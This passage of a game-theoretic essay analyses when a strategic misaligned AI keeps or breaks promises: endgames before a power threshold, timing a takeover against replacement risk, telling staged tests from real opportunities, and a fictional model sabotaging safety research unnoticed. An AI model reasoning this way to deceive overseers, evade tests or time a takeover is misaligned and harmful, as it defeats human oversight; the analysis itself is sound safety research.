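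The endgame lasts five rounds, only one more than when the threshold is 0.5 throughout. With a threshold of 0.99 in every round, it lasts 230 rounds. High stakes at the end do little to prevent early trust, because people can test the AI in the earlier, lower-stakes rounds. Even if the last round required a belief of 0.999999, the endgame would still last five rounds.

The last row of the table is less encouraging. With two rounds left, a strategic AI can break its promise and gain an extra 1, or keep its promise for a chance at the prize of 1,000. As in the constant-stake game, people have to rely on the AI just often enough to make it indifferent between the two, which here means one time in 1,000. They don't have to choose at random if the AI doesn't know who will make the decision and thinks that one official in 1,000 would say yes.

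A committed AI therefore has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of gaining people's trust in the last round. It first has to get through three rounds in which people rely on it only half the time, and a single refusal ends the dealings. A higher prior helps only with the earlier rounds. If the prior were 0.5, the endgame would last two rounds, but people would still agree to the last step only one time in 1,000. To be sure of their trust, the AI would need a prior above 0.99.

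People also gain very little from being able to take the last step. When they are indifferent about relying on the AI, they gain nothing on average by doing so, however valuable a kept promise would be. If they ruled out the last step in advance, a strategic AI would be slightly less likely to keep its promise with five rounds left. They would lose about 0.016 as a result, less than a fiftieth of what they gain from one ordinary kept promise.

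Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a bleaker conclusion for an AI whose motives are common knowledge. If the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, no peaceful equilibrium exists, because people who foresee the attempt will shut it down first. In the trust game, this corresponds to a prior of zero. With a prior of 0.1 and enough rounds, people can benefit for a long time from dealing with the AI, provided they can still refuse the last step.

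The result depends mainly on a strategic AI almost always breaking its promise when two rounds remain. Only then can one kept promise raise people's belief from 0.495 to 0.99. If the AI thinks its chance of gaining their trust in the last round is 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, waiting is worth 2 to it, more than the extra 1 from a breach. Both types of AI then keep the promise. People who still treat the kept promise as strong evidence are 99% sure when they should be 49.5% sure. If they rely on the AI in the last round, they lose 49.5 on average.

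Whether the final test works therefore depends on a difference in the AI's expectations that nobody could measure. People in Ochs and Neral's lending experiment did not react to changed payoffs as this kind of randomising requires, which is another reason not to take the 1-in-1,000 figure literally. The cutoffs for early trust depend on the strategic AI randomising this way later, though not on the size of the prize.

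The model also assumes that a single breach ends trust permanently. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI able to change its own goals would lose less by sacrificing its reputation, because after a breach it could give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word and show people the change. If trust were this easy to regain, a strategic AI would break small promises sooner. But the AI could also make the same change before the last round and become a committed type. People would need evidence that was hard to fake, because the AI would do better still by only pretending to change. It might also hide a mechanism that later restored its old goals.

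### The threshold comes regardless

Now suppose the AI will pass the power threshold on a known date whatever people decide, perhaps because a rival company will give it the computing power it needs. A strategic AI gets the prize of 1,000 whether or not it has kept its earlier promises. In the round before the threshold, it gets 2 + 1,000 by breaking its promise and 1 + 1,000 by keeping it. The prize cancels out of the comparison, whatever its size.

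The AI's record has no effect on what happens at the threshold, so the round before it is the last in which the AI can lose people's trust. The endgame is counted back from that round, with cutoffs of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. With a prior of 0.1, the endgame covers the four rounds before the threshold.

A strategic AI therefore starts to risk breaking its promise at the same point as it would if people could refuse the last step. In the first round of the endgame, it keeps its promise with probability 0.78, compared with 0.79 when people can refuse. The difference is small because a 1-in-1,000 chance of a prize of 1,000 is worth only 1 to the AI, so the prize hardly affects its behaviour when people can refuse, either.

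People do much worse. They cannot refuse the last step, and there is a 90% chance that the AI is strategic. At the threshold, they lose 89 on average. They may find out beforehand that the AI is strategic, but by assumption they cannot stop it.

This case requires the AI to be almost certain that a breach won't endanger the prize. Suppose people could respond to a breach with an emergency measure that had a 1% chance of keeping the AI from the threshold. The AI would then lose 10 on average by breaking a promise and gain only 1, so it would keep every ordinary promise. It would do the same whenever a breach lowered its chance of reaching the threshold by more than 1 in 1,000.

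A weak ability to stop the AI therefore improves its behaviour in ordinary rounds but also removes the warning, because both types now behave the same way until the threshold.

### Only the AI sees the threshold

People may not know when an AI will pass the threshold, even if the AI does. At best, they can estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the AI will pass the threshold in the coming round if it has not done so yet. Suppose that a strategic AI breaks its promise as soon as it passes the threshold, and that if people catch it breaking a promise before then, it can never reach the threshold.

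Until then, the AI has good reason to keep every small promise. With a hazard of 0.2% per round and a discount factor of 0.99, the prospect of the prize is worth about 165 to it today, while breaking a promise would gain it an extra 1. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, it waits for an opportunity worth losing its influence for.

Suppose people gain 1 in each round in which they rely on the AI and it keeps its word, but would lose 1,000 if it betrayed them at the threshold. A betrayal requires both that the AI is strategic and that it reaches the threshold in that round. People should therefore stop relying on it when

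gain from one round < hazard × (1 − belief) × loss.

If they think the AI is as likely to be committed as not, they should stop when the hazard exceeds 0.2%, because 0.002 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1. The limit is about 0.11% if they put the probability of commitment at 0.1, and 10% if they put it at 0.99. This rule is nearly the same as the usual trust threshold, which requires the chance of a kept promise to be at least 1,000/1,001.

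A round without a betrayal is slight evidence that the AI is committed, because a strategic AI might have reached the threshold in that round and acted. By Bayes' rule, each such round multiplies the odds that the AI is committed by 1 / (1 − hazard). At a hazard of 0.2%, raising the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1,100 rounds. If the AI was too weak to reach the threshold in any of those rounds, the belief does not rise.

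The stopping rule is based on only one round at a time. If the hazard stayed constant, patient people could accept a little more risk, since each quiet round would make them more confident in later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a belief of 0.5, this raises the limit from 0.2% to about 0.22%. The rule is exact if the hazard rises fast enough to outweigh the reassurance from quiet rounds. At the 0.2% limit, the hazard would have to rise by about a thousandth of its value per round, so the rule is probably good enough for an AI that is improving quickly.

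A more serious difficulty is that people have to know the hazard. If they think it is 0.2% when it is really 2%, they lose an average of 10 per round by relying on the AI, for a gain of 1. The AI's good behaviour will not reveal the mistake, because a strategic AI keeps its promises until it reaches the threshold, whichever hazard is correct. People would need evidence about its capabilities, such as how well it can evade monitoring or run its own computers.

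The result also requires that the AI not know when people will stop relying on it. If it knew the date and could not reach the threshold afterward, a strategic AI that had not reached the threshold by the last round before that date would have nothing left to protect, so it would take the extra 1. Trust would then depend on an endgame like the one in the first case. Announcing a date could lead a strategic AI to expose itself through a minor breach, but it could also prompt the AI to attempt something more dangerous while it still could.

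### Power that grows gradually

In the model so far, the AI is either too weak to break its promises safely or strong enough to be certain of success. More realistically, its chance of success would grow over time, and it would have to decide when to act.

Saklakov studies a simpler version of this decision. In each round, the AI earns a reward of 1 and people may shut it down. It can instead pay a one-time cost to take control, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per round, cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI, and taking control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI therefore takes control if the cost is less than 48.75. Because nothing changes from round to round, it acts either at once or never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made the AI more likely to succeed.

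A simple rule covers that case. Let s be the AI's chance of success now, s′ its chance in the next round and r the risk that people replace it in between. A successful attempt brings the same prize in either round, and an AI that fails or is replaced gets nothing. Waiting one round is better than acting now if

ρ(1 − r)s′ > s.

With ρ at 0.99 and a replacement risk of 5%, the left-hand side is 0.9405 × s′. If the chance of success is about to rise from 0.10 to 0.12, waiting is worth 0.113 of the prize and acting is worth 0.10, so the AI waits. If the chance will rise only to 0.105, waiting is worth 0.099, so the AI acts. The two options are equal when the chance grows by about 6.3% of its current value per round.

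The rule leaves out the payoff of 1 that the AI earns by keeping its promise while it waits. With a prize of 1,000, counting that payoff raises the value of waiting in the second example to 99.75, still just below the 100 from acting. If the AI's chance of success stopped growing at 10%, it would hold off forever only if honest dealing earned it about 6 per round. The payments that Redwood Research proposes for misaligned AIs could help make up the shortfall. But the payment needed to make the AI hold off forever rises with its chance of success.

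The table shows how replacement affects an AI whose chance of success rises over six rounds from 10% to 13%, 16%, 18%, 19% and finally 19.5%, where it stays.

| Replacement risk per round | Round in which the AI acts | Chance of success in that round | Chance that the AI lasts until then and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 6 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| **5%** | 4 | 18% | 15.4% |
| **20%** | 2 | 13% | 10.4% |
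| **50%** | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Frequent replacement makes the AI act earlier and with a smaller chance of success. That lowers the danger from any one AI, but each replacement may be another strategic AI facing the same choice. In every row, the AI acts even though it will probably fail.

With a 5% risk of replacement, the AI in the table waits while its chance of success is growing quickly and acts once growth slows. People might take that slowdown as a sign that the danger has passed.

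Replacement also weakens the AI's reason to keep small promises. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently. This risk can make reputation useless even to a very patient player whose actions are all visible, because the player may not be there to benefit from it. In the promise game, a strategic AI keeps its word only if it gives the next round a weight of at least one half. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 60% risk of replacement, that weight would be only about 0.4, so the AI would break small promises immediately.

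Luo also finds two conditions under which reputation still works fully. First, acting like the committed type has to be worthwhile despite the risk that the game will end. Second, people who hold the same belief about the player have to treat it the same way. Without the second condition, there are equilibria in which the player does very badly even though it could have built a reputation. People can help meet the first condition by making replacement depend on conduct, so that an AI that keeps its promises can expect to stay in use longer.

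How much an AI loses by being replaced depends on its successor. Redwood Research points out that a misaligned AI might benefit if later AIs happened to share its goals. Suppose a successor has an even chance of pursuing those goals as effectively as the AI could. The effective risk of replacement then falls from 5% to 2.5%, and a rise in the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.105 favours waiting. Redwood Research suggests that developers could make shared goals less likely by changing major parts of the training process between generations. By the waiting rule, this would also give each AI more reason to act early.

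Safeguards can have a similar effect if the AI knows they are coming. An AI that expects a new security system to cut its chance of success from 10% to 5% has no reason to wait. People would do better to introduce such measures while the AI's chance of success is still too small to justify an attempt. In Redwood Research's fictional example, a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q finds security flaws in its data centre, but none is promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught, so it never attempts a takeover. With the payoffs used here and a 5% replacement risk, keeping promises indefinitely is worth about 17 to a strategic AI, so it would prefer an immediate attempt only if its chance of success was above about 1.7%.

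Comparing acting now with waiting one round is enough to decide when to act only if growth, once slow, stays slow. Suppose the AI's chance will rise from 0.10 to 0.105 next round and to 0.13 the round after. Waiting one round is worse than acting now, but waiting two is better, because 0.9405² × 0.13 is about 0.115. An AI that expects a breakthrough may therefore stay honest through a long period of slow progress.

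The rule also assumes that the AI can judge its own chances. An AI that overestimates them may act when it is almost certain to fail, and one that underestimates them may keep its promises long after it could have broken them safely. Anyone predicting when the AI will act needs to know how powerful it believes it is, as well as how powerful it actually is.

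## Whose reputation it is and who is watching

An AI that has grown too strong for people to punish may still have to deal with others. It might trade with rival AIs, divide work among its own copies or expect a stronger power to appear later. If it would lose their trust by breaking a promise to people, it has not passed the power threshold. Whether they would react depends on what they would infer from the broken promise about how the AI will treat them.

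### When a breach spoils other relationships

Governments that borrow abroad can be in a similar position. As Bulow and Rogoff showed, a government that can save abroad eventually has no use for its lenders, so a reputation for repaying cannot by itself support loans. Cole and Kehoe (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, asked when such a government would repay anyway to protect its other relationships.

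In the earlier example, a government owes 1.25 and the interest rate is 25%. Suppose it also employs workers who produce 2 every year, and it has promised to pay them 1. If the workers would stop trusting it after a default, a government that defaults may as well cheat them too. Doing both saves 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 but loses a surplus of 1 in every later year, which is worth 1 / 0.25 = 4 today. The loss is larger than the saving, so the government repays its lenders even though it no longer needs them. If the labour relationship were only 40% as large, cheating everyone would save 1.65 and cost 1.6, so the government would default.

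The other relationship must have lasting benefits. In their Minneapolis Fed article, Cole and Kehoe point out that a second group of bankers would not help, because defaulting on both loans doubles both the gains and the losses. A joint project such as a single space station would not help either, because the partners have nothing left to protect once they finish it. An AI's need for other AIs might be temporary in the same way if it eventually outgrew them too.

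The workers also need a reason to care how the government treats its bankers. The endless version of the model has another equilibrium in which they ignore this and nobody lends. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, supply a reason by adding a small probability that the government is honest, meaning that it would suffer greatly from breaking any contract. A default on either contract then proves that the government isn't honest, and neither bankers nor workers deal with it again. With the numbers above and a 0.1 prior probability of honesty, an ordinary government borrows and repays as if it were bound to do so until five or six years before the end, however long the game is.

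Cole and Kehoe's example is Peru under Alan García, who became president in 1985. He limited debt payments to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, and investors moved their money out of the country faster. The case fits the theory, but García broke his commitments to lenders and oil companies at about the same time. Investors may have reacted to his treatment of the oil companies, which were investors too, and would perhaps have stayed if he had broken only his commitments to lenders.

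### Honest only with mechanics

The workers' inference depends on the honest type being honest with everyone. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a different type, a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics because they can tell whether a car works, but cheats customers who can't. An AI might likewise keep its deals with AIs that can read its intentions and break those it makes with people. The essay also notes that all or nearly all human cultures have promises, but not all of them have a norm of keeping deals with strangers and foreigners. Selective honesty is therefore common enough among people that other AIs might well expect it.

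Cole and Kehoe accept that some kinds of doubt about a government would produce no spillover, but add that reputation would still support lending as long as one possible type hated breaking either contract. That seems too strong. Suppose other AIs give a 1% probability to an AI that keeps its word to everyone and 1% to one that keeps its word only to the powerful. The second type would break a promise to people, and so would the strategic type.

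Before the AI breaks a promise to people, the chance that it is committed to keeping its promises to other AIs is 2%. The breach rules out the type that is honest with everyone, which lowers that chance to about 1%. With a trust threshold of one half, this lengthens the endgame between the AIs from six rounds to seven. If they expect to deal with each other for thousands of rounds, the AI loses almost nothing by cheating people. If the other AIs had ruled out the possibility that it was honest only with AIs, the same breach would have ended their dealings at once.

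Other AIs might not rely on the record at all if they could read each other's code, as FairBot does. The AI's own copies would give it even less reason to protect its reputation. If they shared its goals, they would welcome a breach that served those goals.

A better argument for spillover applies when the AIs are growing at different speeds. The slower AI may one day be as powerless as people are now, so it has reason to care how the faster one treats parties it no longer needs. A broken promise to people would be good evidence of this. The faster AI therefore has a reason to treat people well, but only while it still needs the slower one.

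### A supremacy that might be a test

An AI may also be unsure whether anyone is still watching. Developers can test an AI by making it look as if it could break its word without consequences, so an AI that seems to have passed the power threshold has reason to wonder whether it is being tested.

In the earlier case, keeping its promises brings the AI a total of 50, a successful breach brings 460 and a failed one brings nothing. The AI breaks its promise if it thinks the opportunity has more than about an 11% chance of being real. Suppose developers stage 99 opportunities for every real one. If the AI cannot tell them apart, each has a 1% chance of being real, and the AI keeps its word every time. If it recognises 95% of the staged ones, only about five of them still look real. An opportunity that looks real then has about a 17% chance of being real, so the AI takes it.

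This protection would probably weaken as AIs became better at recognising tests. While it lasted, different types of AI would behave alike (pooling), so passing the tests would not show which type an AI was. An AI that seemed to control the whole world could suspect a test only if it thought some greater power could have faked that world. It would also have to guess whether that power cared about promises made to people.

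### Restraint without a promise

Even an AI with no reputation to protect might have reasons not to ruin people. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. Thompson considers four situations:

| Situation | What people can do | When the AI holds back | What people get |
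|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | punish theft | if punishing costs people less than tolerating the theft | the market price |
| **Rival AIs** | move some production to a rival | if the AI is patient | they lose part of their zinc |
| **Monopoly** | nothing | if the AI is patient | they lose part of their zinc |
| **Trade on credit** | produce only for themselves until paid | if the AI is patient enough to pay in advance | the market price |

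Sanctions might include fines or limits on the AI's electricity and computing power. They deter theft only if people would impose them, as with the shutdown threat in the promise game. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can leave. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, s what it can steal in each later round, and T what it gets per round by taking only part. It takes only part when

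ρ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, s is 2 and T is 6, the discount factor has to be at least one half.

The same condition applies if the AI has no rivals. People cannot flee, but they have little reason to keep producing after losing everything. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an "encompassing interest". A ruler who takes a share of everything people produce gains when they produce more, so a patient ruler taxes them instead of ruining them.

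In the last situation, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Suppose the zinc is worth 4 to the AI, net of what it pays, and ignoring people is worth 3. The AI then pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 0.75. Thompson describes people as worse off in each successive situation. But under his payoffs, people who sell on credit do as well as people who can impose sanctions.

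He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

This conclusion depends on what the AI could produce without people. In Thompson's model, an AI that steals everything gets less in later rounds than one that taxes people, because people are the only source of zinc. Suppose the AI could instead clear people away and use its own machines on the same land to produce 7 per round. It would then get 10 in the first round and 7 in every later round, compared with 6 in every round if it left people in place and taxed them. Clearing people away is better at any discount factor, and the more patient the AI is, the more it loses by leaving them there.

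Thompson's defence relies on comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it might gain by leaving that work to them and spending its computing power on interstellar engineering. This explains why the AI might trade with people who are already there, but it doesn't show that their work would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. If their work were worth less, a patient AI could also bring about the worst outcome.

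Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people and might harm them only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if they had nothing it wanted.

In Thompson's model, none of the AI's restraint depends on a promise. The AI taxes people because that serves its interests in every round, and it would do the same if it had once promised them half the universe. The closest thing to a promise is Thompson's suggestion that the AI might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax. People would produce more if they expected to keep more, but they would first have to believe that the limit would last. His argument also gives the AI no reason to spare people who produce nothing it wants, who would most need it to keep a promise.

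### Which AI made the promise?

So far, the AI has been a single party that makes a promise and is still there when the time comes to keep it. In practice, its reputation could belong to any of the following:

| Holder | When its dealings end | What it can lose by a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **A running copy** | when its task ends | little or nothing of its own |
| **A model** | when the developer replaces it | its remaining time in use |
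| **A line of models** | when the developer abandons the line or loses control of it | people's trust in later models |
| **A developer** | when it closes or loses control of its AI | its customers and its freedom to operate |

Even a single model may not act as one party. Redwood Research points out that an AI will by default forget a negotiation once it is over, so a deal made in one conversation has to be passed on to the copies working elsewhere. People could add a summary of the deal to later prompts or train the AI on documents about it, which Redwood Research thinks would probably work best. The AI may also be fragmented, scheming in some contexts and merely chasing rewards in others, in which case one copy's good conduct is weaker evidence of how the others will behave.

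A model's dealings with people can end long before it becomes powerful. Redwood Research argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. In its fictional example, CoCo-Q is in use in March 2028, and the developer deploys CoCo-R that December. Suppose a model knows when it will be retired and cares only about its own dealings. With a prior of 0.1 and a trust threshold of one half, a strategic model may start breaking promises four rounds before its retirement, even though it is far too weak to take over. If the model were in use for only three rounds, people would never rely on it.

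These early breaches could warn people about later models, but only if people noticed the breaches. CoCo-Q sabotages AI safety research in areas where its work is hard to check, and people never find out that it is misaligned. They deploy CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and the deployment eventually leads to a takeover.

A model would have a reason to protect its successor's reputation if it expected to benefit from the successor's power. This could happen if the two models had similar goals or if the successor rewarded the older model for its help. Redwood Research guesses that a trade between the two AIs would be less promising than one with people, because the AIs cannot negotiate in advance. The older model could also try to pass its own goals on to its successor, but it would have to succeed at alignment where its developer had failed, and do so in secret and with less feedback.

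*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a weaker AI may not be able to bind the stronger AI it becomes to its promises. If so, a separately trained successor would have even less connection to those promises, and the older model's record would be useful only as evidence of what the same developer's training tends to produce.

Suppose people are 99% sure that the old model was committed. The new model has the same type with probability r. Otherwise its type is a fresh draw, with a 10% chance of being committed. The probability that the new model is committed is

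0.99r + 0.1(1 − r).

This is about 0.55 if r is one half and 0.90 if r is 0.9. A truster who needs to be 99% sure should therefore refuse to rely on the new model, even after an almost perfect test of the old one. The developer can raise r by changing little between generations, but that would conflict with Redwood Research's suggestion to change the training process.

### Names that outlive their owners

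Firms face a similar problem when their owners retire. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) separates a firm's reputation from the people who run it. It treats the firm as a name that each owner buys from the previous one and later sells to the next. The name keeps its price unless an owner abuses it, which makes it worthless.

In the promise game, suppose a trustee deals for only one round and has bought a name for 6. If it keeps its promise, it earns 5 and resells the name for 6, for a net gain of 5. If it breaks the promise, it earns 10 but cannot sell the name, for a net gain of 4. Keeping the promise is better whenever the name sells for more than 5, so a party can have a reason to be honest even if it will never deal again.

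A clean record requires agreement about what counts as a breach. *A Retrospective* (Itoh, 2016) explains that Kreps saw corporate culture as a set of principles that helps people judge whether a firm has acted fairly in situations nobody foresaw. Many such situations would arise if a promise had to last through several generations of AI. Without clear principles, people might not be able to tell whether a later model had broken the promise.

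Model generations also fit Kreps's theory poorly because an owner who sells a name receives its price, whereas a retiring model gets nothing when its developer gives the name to the next version. Redwood Research's proposed payments could fill this gap. A foundation would hold money for a particular AI and spend it on that AI's behalf, possibly long after its retirement. If the payment depended on the AI's record, it would work like the price of the name. The payment would have to exceed what the AI could gain by breaking a promise, which is easy for small promises and very hard at the power threshold.

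Marvel and Ye (2008) found in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* that when firms can sell their trademarks, successful firms receive the full value of their reputation at the sale but earn smaller premiums for good performance beforehand. This delay leaves everyone worse off if they discount the future. An impatient AI would similarly give little weight to a payment after its retirement.

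*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) develops the idea of reputation as an asset that people can trade. In the related model of *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, clients cannot see when a name changes hands. But clients can see when an AI developer releases a new model, so they may give less weight to the old model's record. They would have good reason to, because *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) finds no equilibrium in which only good types buy names. A strategic AI could inherit a good name even more easily, because the developer would assign the name without knowing the AI's type.

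The developer fits the theory better than its models do, because it outlasts them, profits from their good name and loses customers when they misbehave. This gives it a reason to train and supervise them well, although it may also be tempted to hide their breaches. But the developer's reputation restrains a model only as long as the developer controls that model.

Kreps's solution also requires that nobody can identify the last owner of the name in advance. Otherwise trust unravels backward from the last owner, who cannot resell the name and so has no reason to protect it. The same would happen with AIs if everyone knew which generation would pass the power threshold and knew that every generation was strategic.
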